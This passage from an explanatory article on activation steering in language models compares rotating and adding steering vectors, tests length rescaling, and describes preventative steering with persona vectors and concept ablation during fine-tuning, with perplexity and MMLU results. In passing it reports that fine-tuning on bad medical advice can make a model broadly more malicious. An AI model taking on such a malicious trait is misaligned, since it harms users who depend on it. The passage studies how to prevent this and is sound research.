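| Add a multiple of the vector | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |

All three steered activations point in the same direction. But when the length is fixed, increasing the new component shrinks the rest of the activation, here by 29%, including information the model has computed about the rest of the text. Later layers in most of these models rescale an activation before processing it, so the shrinkage probably matters because it makes earlier content smaller relative to what those layers add.

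Aparin and Gaintseva found the same pattern in the models' performance. The methods had similar effects at low strengths, but at a cosine of 0.7, rotating the activations without changing their length raised perplexity sharply and reduced MMLU accuracy. Adding enough of the vector to reach the same cosine did much less damage. Lengthening the rotated activations by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the target behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

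This fix takes little compute, but it has no rule for choosing the length. The experiments covered only four lengths, from 10% shorter to 20% longer, and the longest always gave the lowest perplexity at the highest steering strength, so the best length may be longer than any tested. The experiments also covered steering at only one depth, three-quarters of the way through each model. The fix helps most where steering has done serious damage, with little gain when steering is mild.

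Their results are also relevant to the rescaling safeguard in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, because ordinary CAA performed almost identically to a version that restored each activation's original length after steering. If the same is true of SAE features, the cap and the repetition penalty probably caused most of the drop in perplexity from 82 to 30.

### Steering during training

Another option is to steer a model during fine-tuning and not afterward. Fine-tuning can change a model's character in unintended ways, for instance when a dataset of bad medical advice makes it more malicious in general. Preventative steering counters this with persona vectors, which represent character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can build such a vector, a difference of means, from only a plain description of the trait.

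The vector added during training has to point towards the unwanted trait. If the training data would pull the model towards malice, adding a malice vector supplies that shift, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. Removing the vector after training also removes the malice it supplied. Users then run the model without a steering vector, which could make it less fluent, or a detector, which could misfire.

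One informal test suggests that the side effects can be small. The experimenters fine-tuned a model on medical questions with correct answers while adding an "evil" vector, at a strength that had been enough to prevent malice when they trained on flawed answers. These were the results:

| Model | MMLU (%) | Medical answers with mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 68.8 | 4 |
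| Fine-tuned with steering | 72.3 | 4 |

Steering prevented nearly all of the drop in MMLU accuracy from fine-tuning, and the model still learned the medical material equally well. The second result matters because a vector that merely slowed learning would also have protected MMLU accuracy. But this was a preliminary experiment with one vector and one dataset, and ordinary variation between training runs might account for part of the 3.5-point difference. The data was also harmless, so the test measured how much steering reduces performance when there is nothing to prevent. A developer would also want to know how much it reduces performance when the training data is flawed.

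Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, projects an unwanted direction out during training rather than adding it, so the model has to fit the data without using that concept. The ablation stops when training ends. SHIFT with retraining is similar, but it trains only the final classifier and keeps the ablation in place afterwards. Independent tests of concept ablation fine-tuning seem to be lacking, so its effect on general capability is uncertain.

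Both training methods require someone to know before training starts which trait or concept to guard against. If they choose wrongly, they have to train the model again, whereas with a steered model they could turn down the steering strength.
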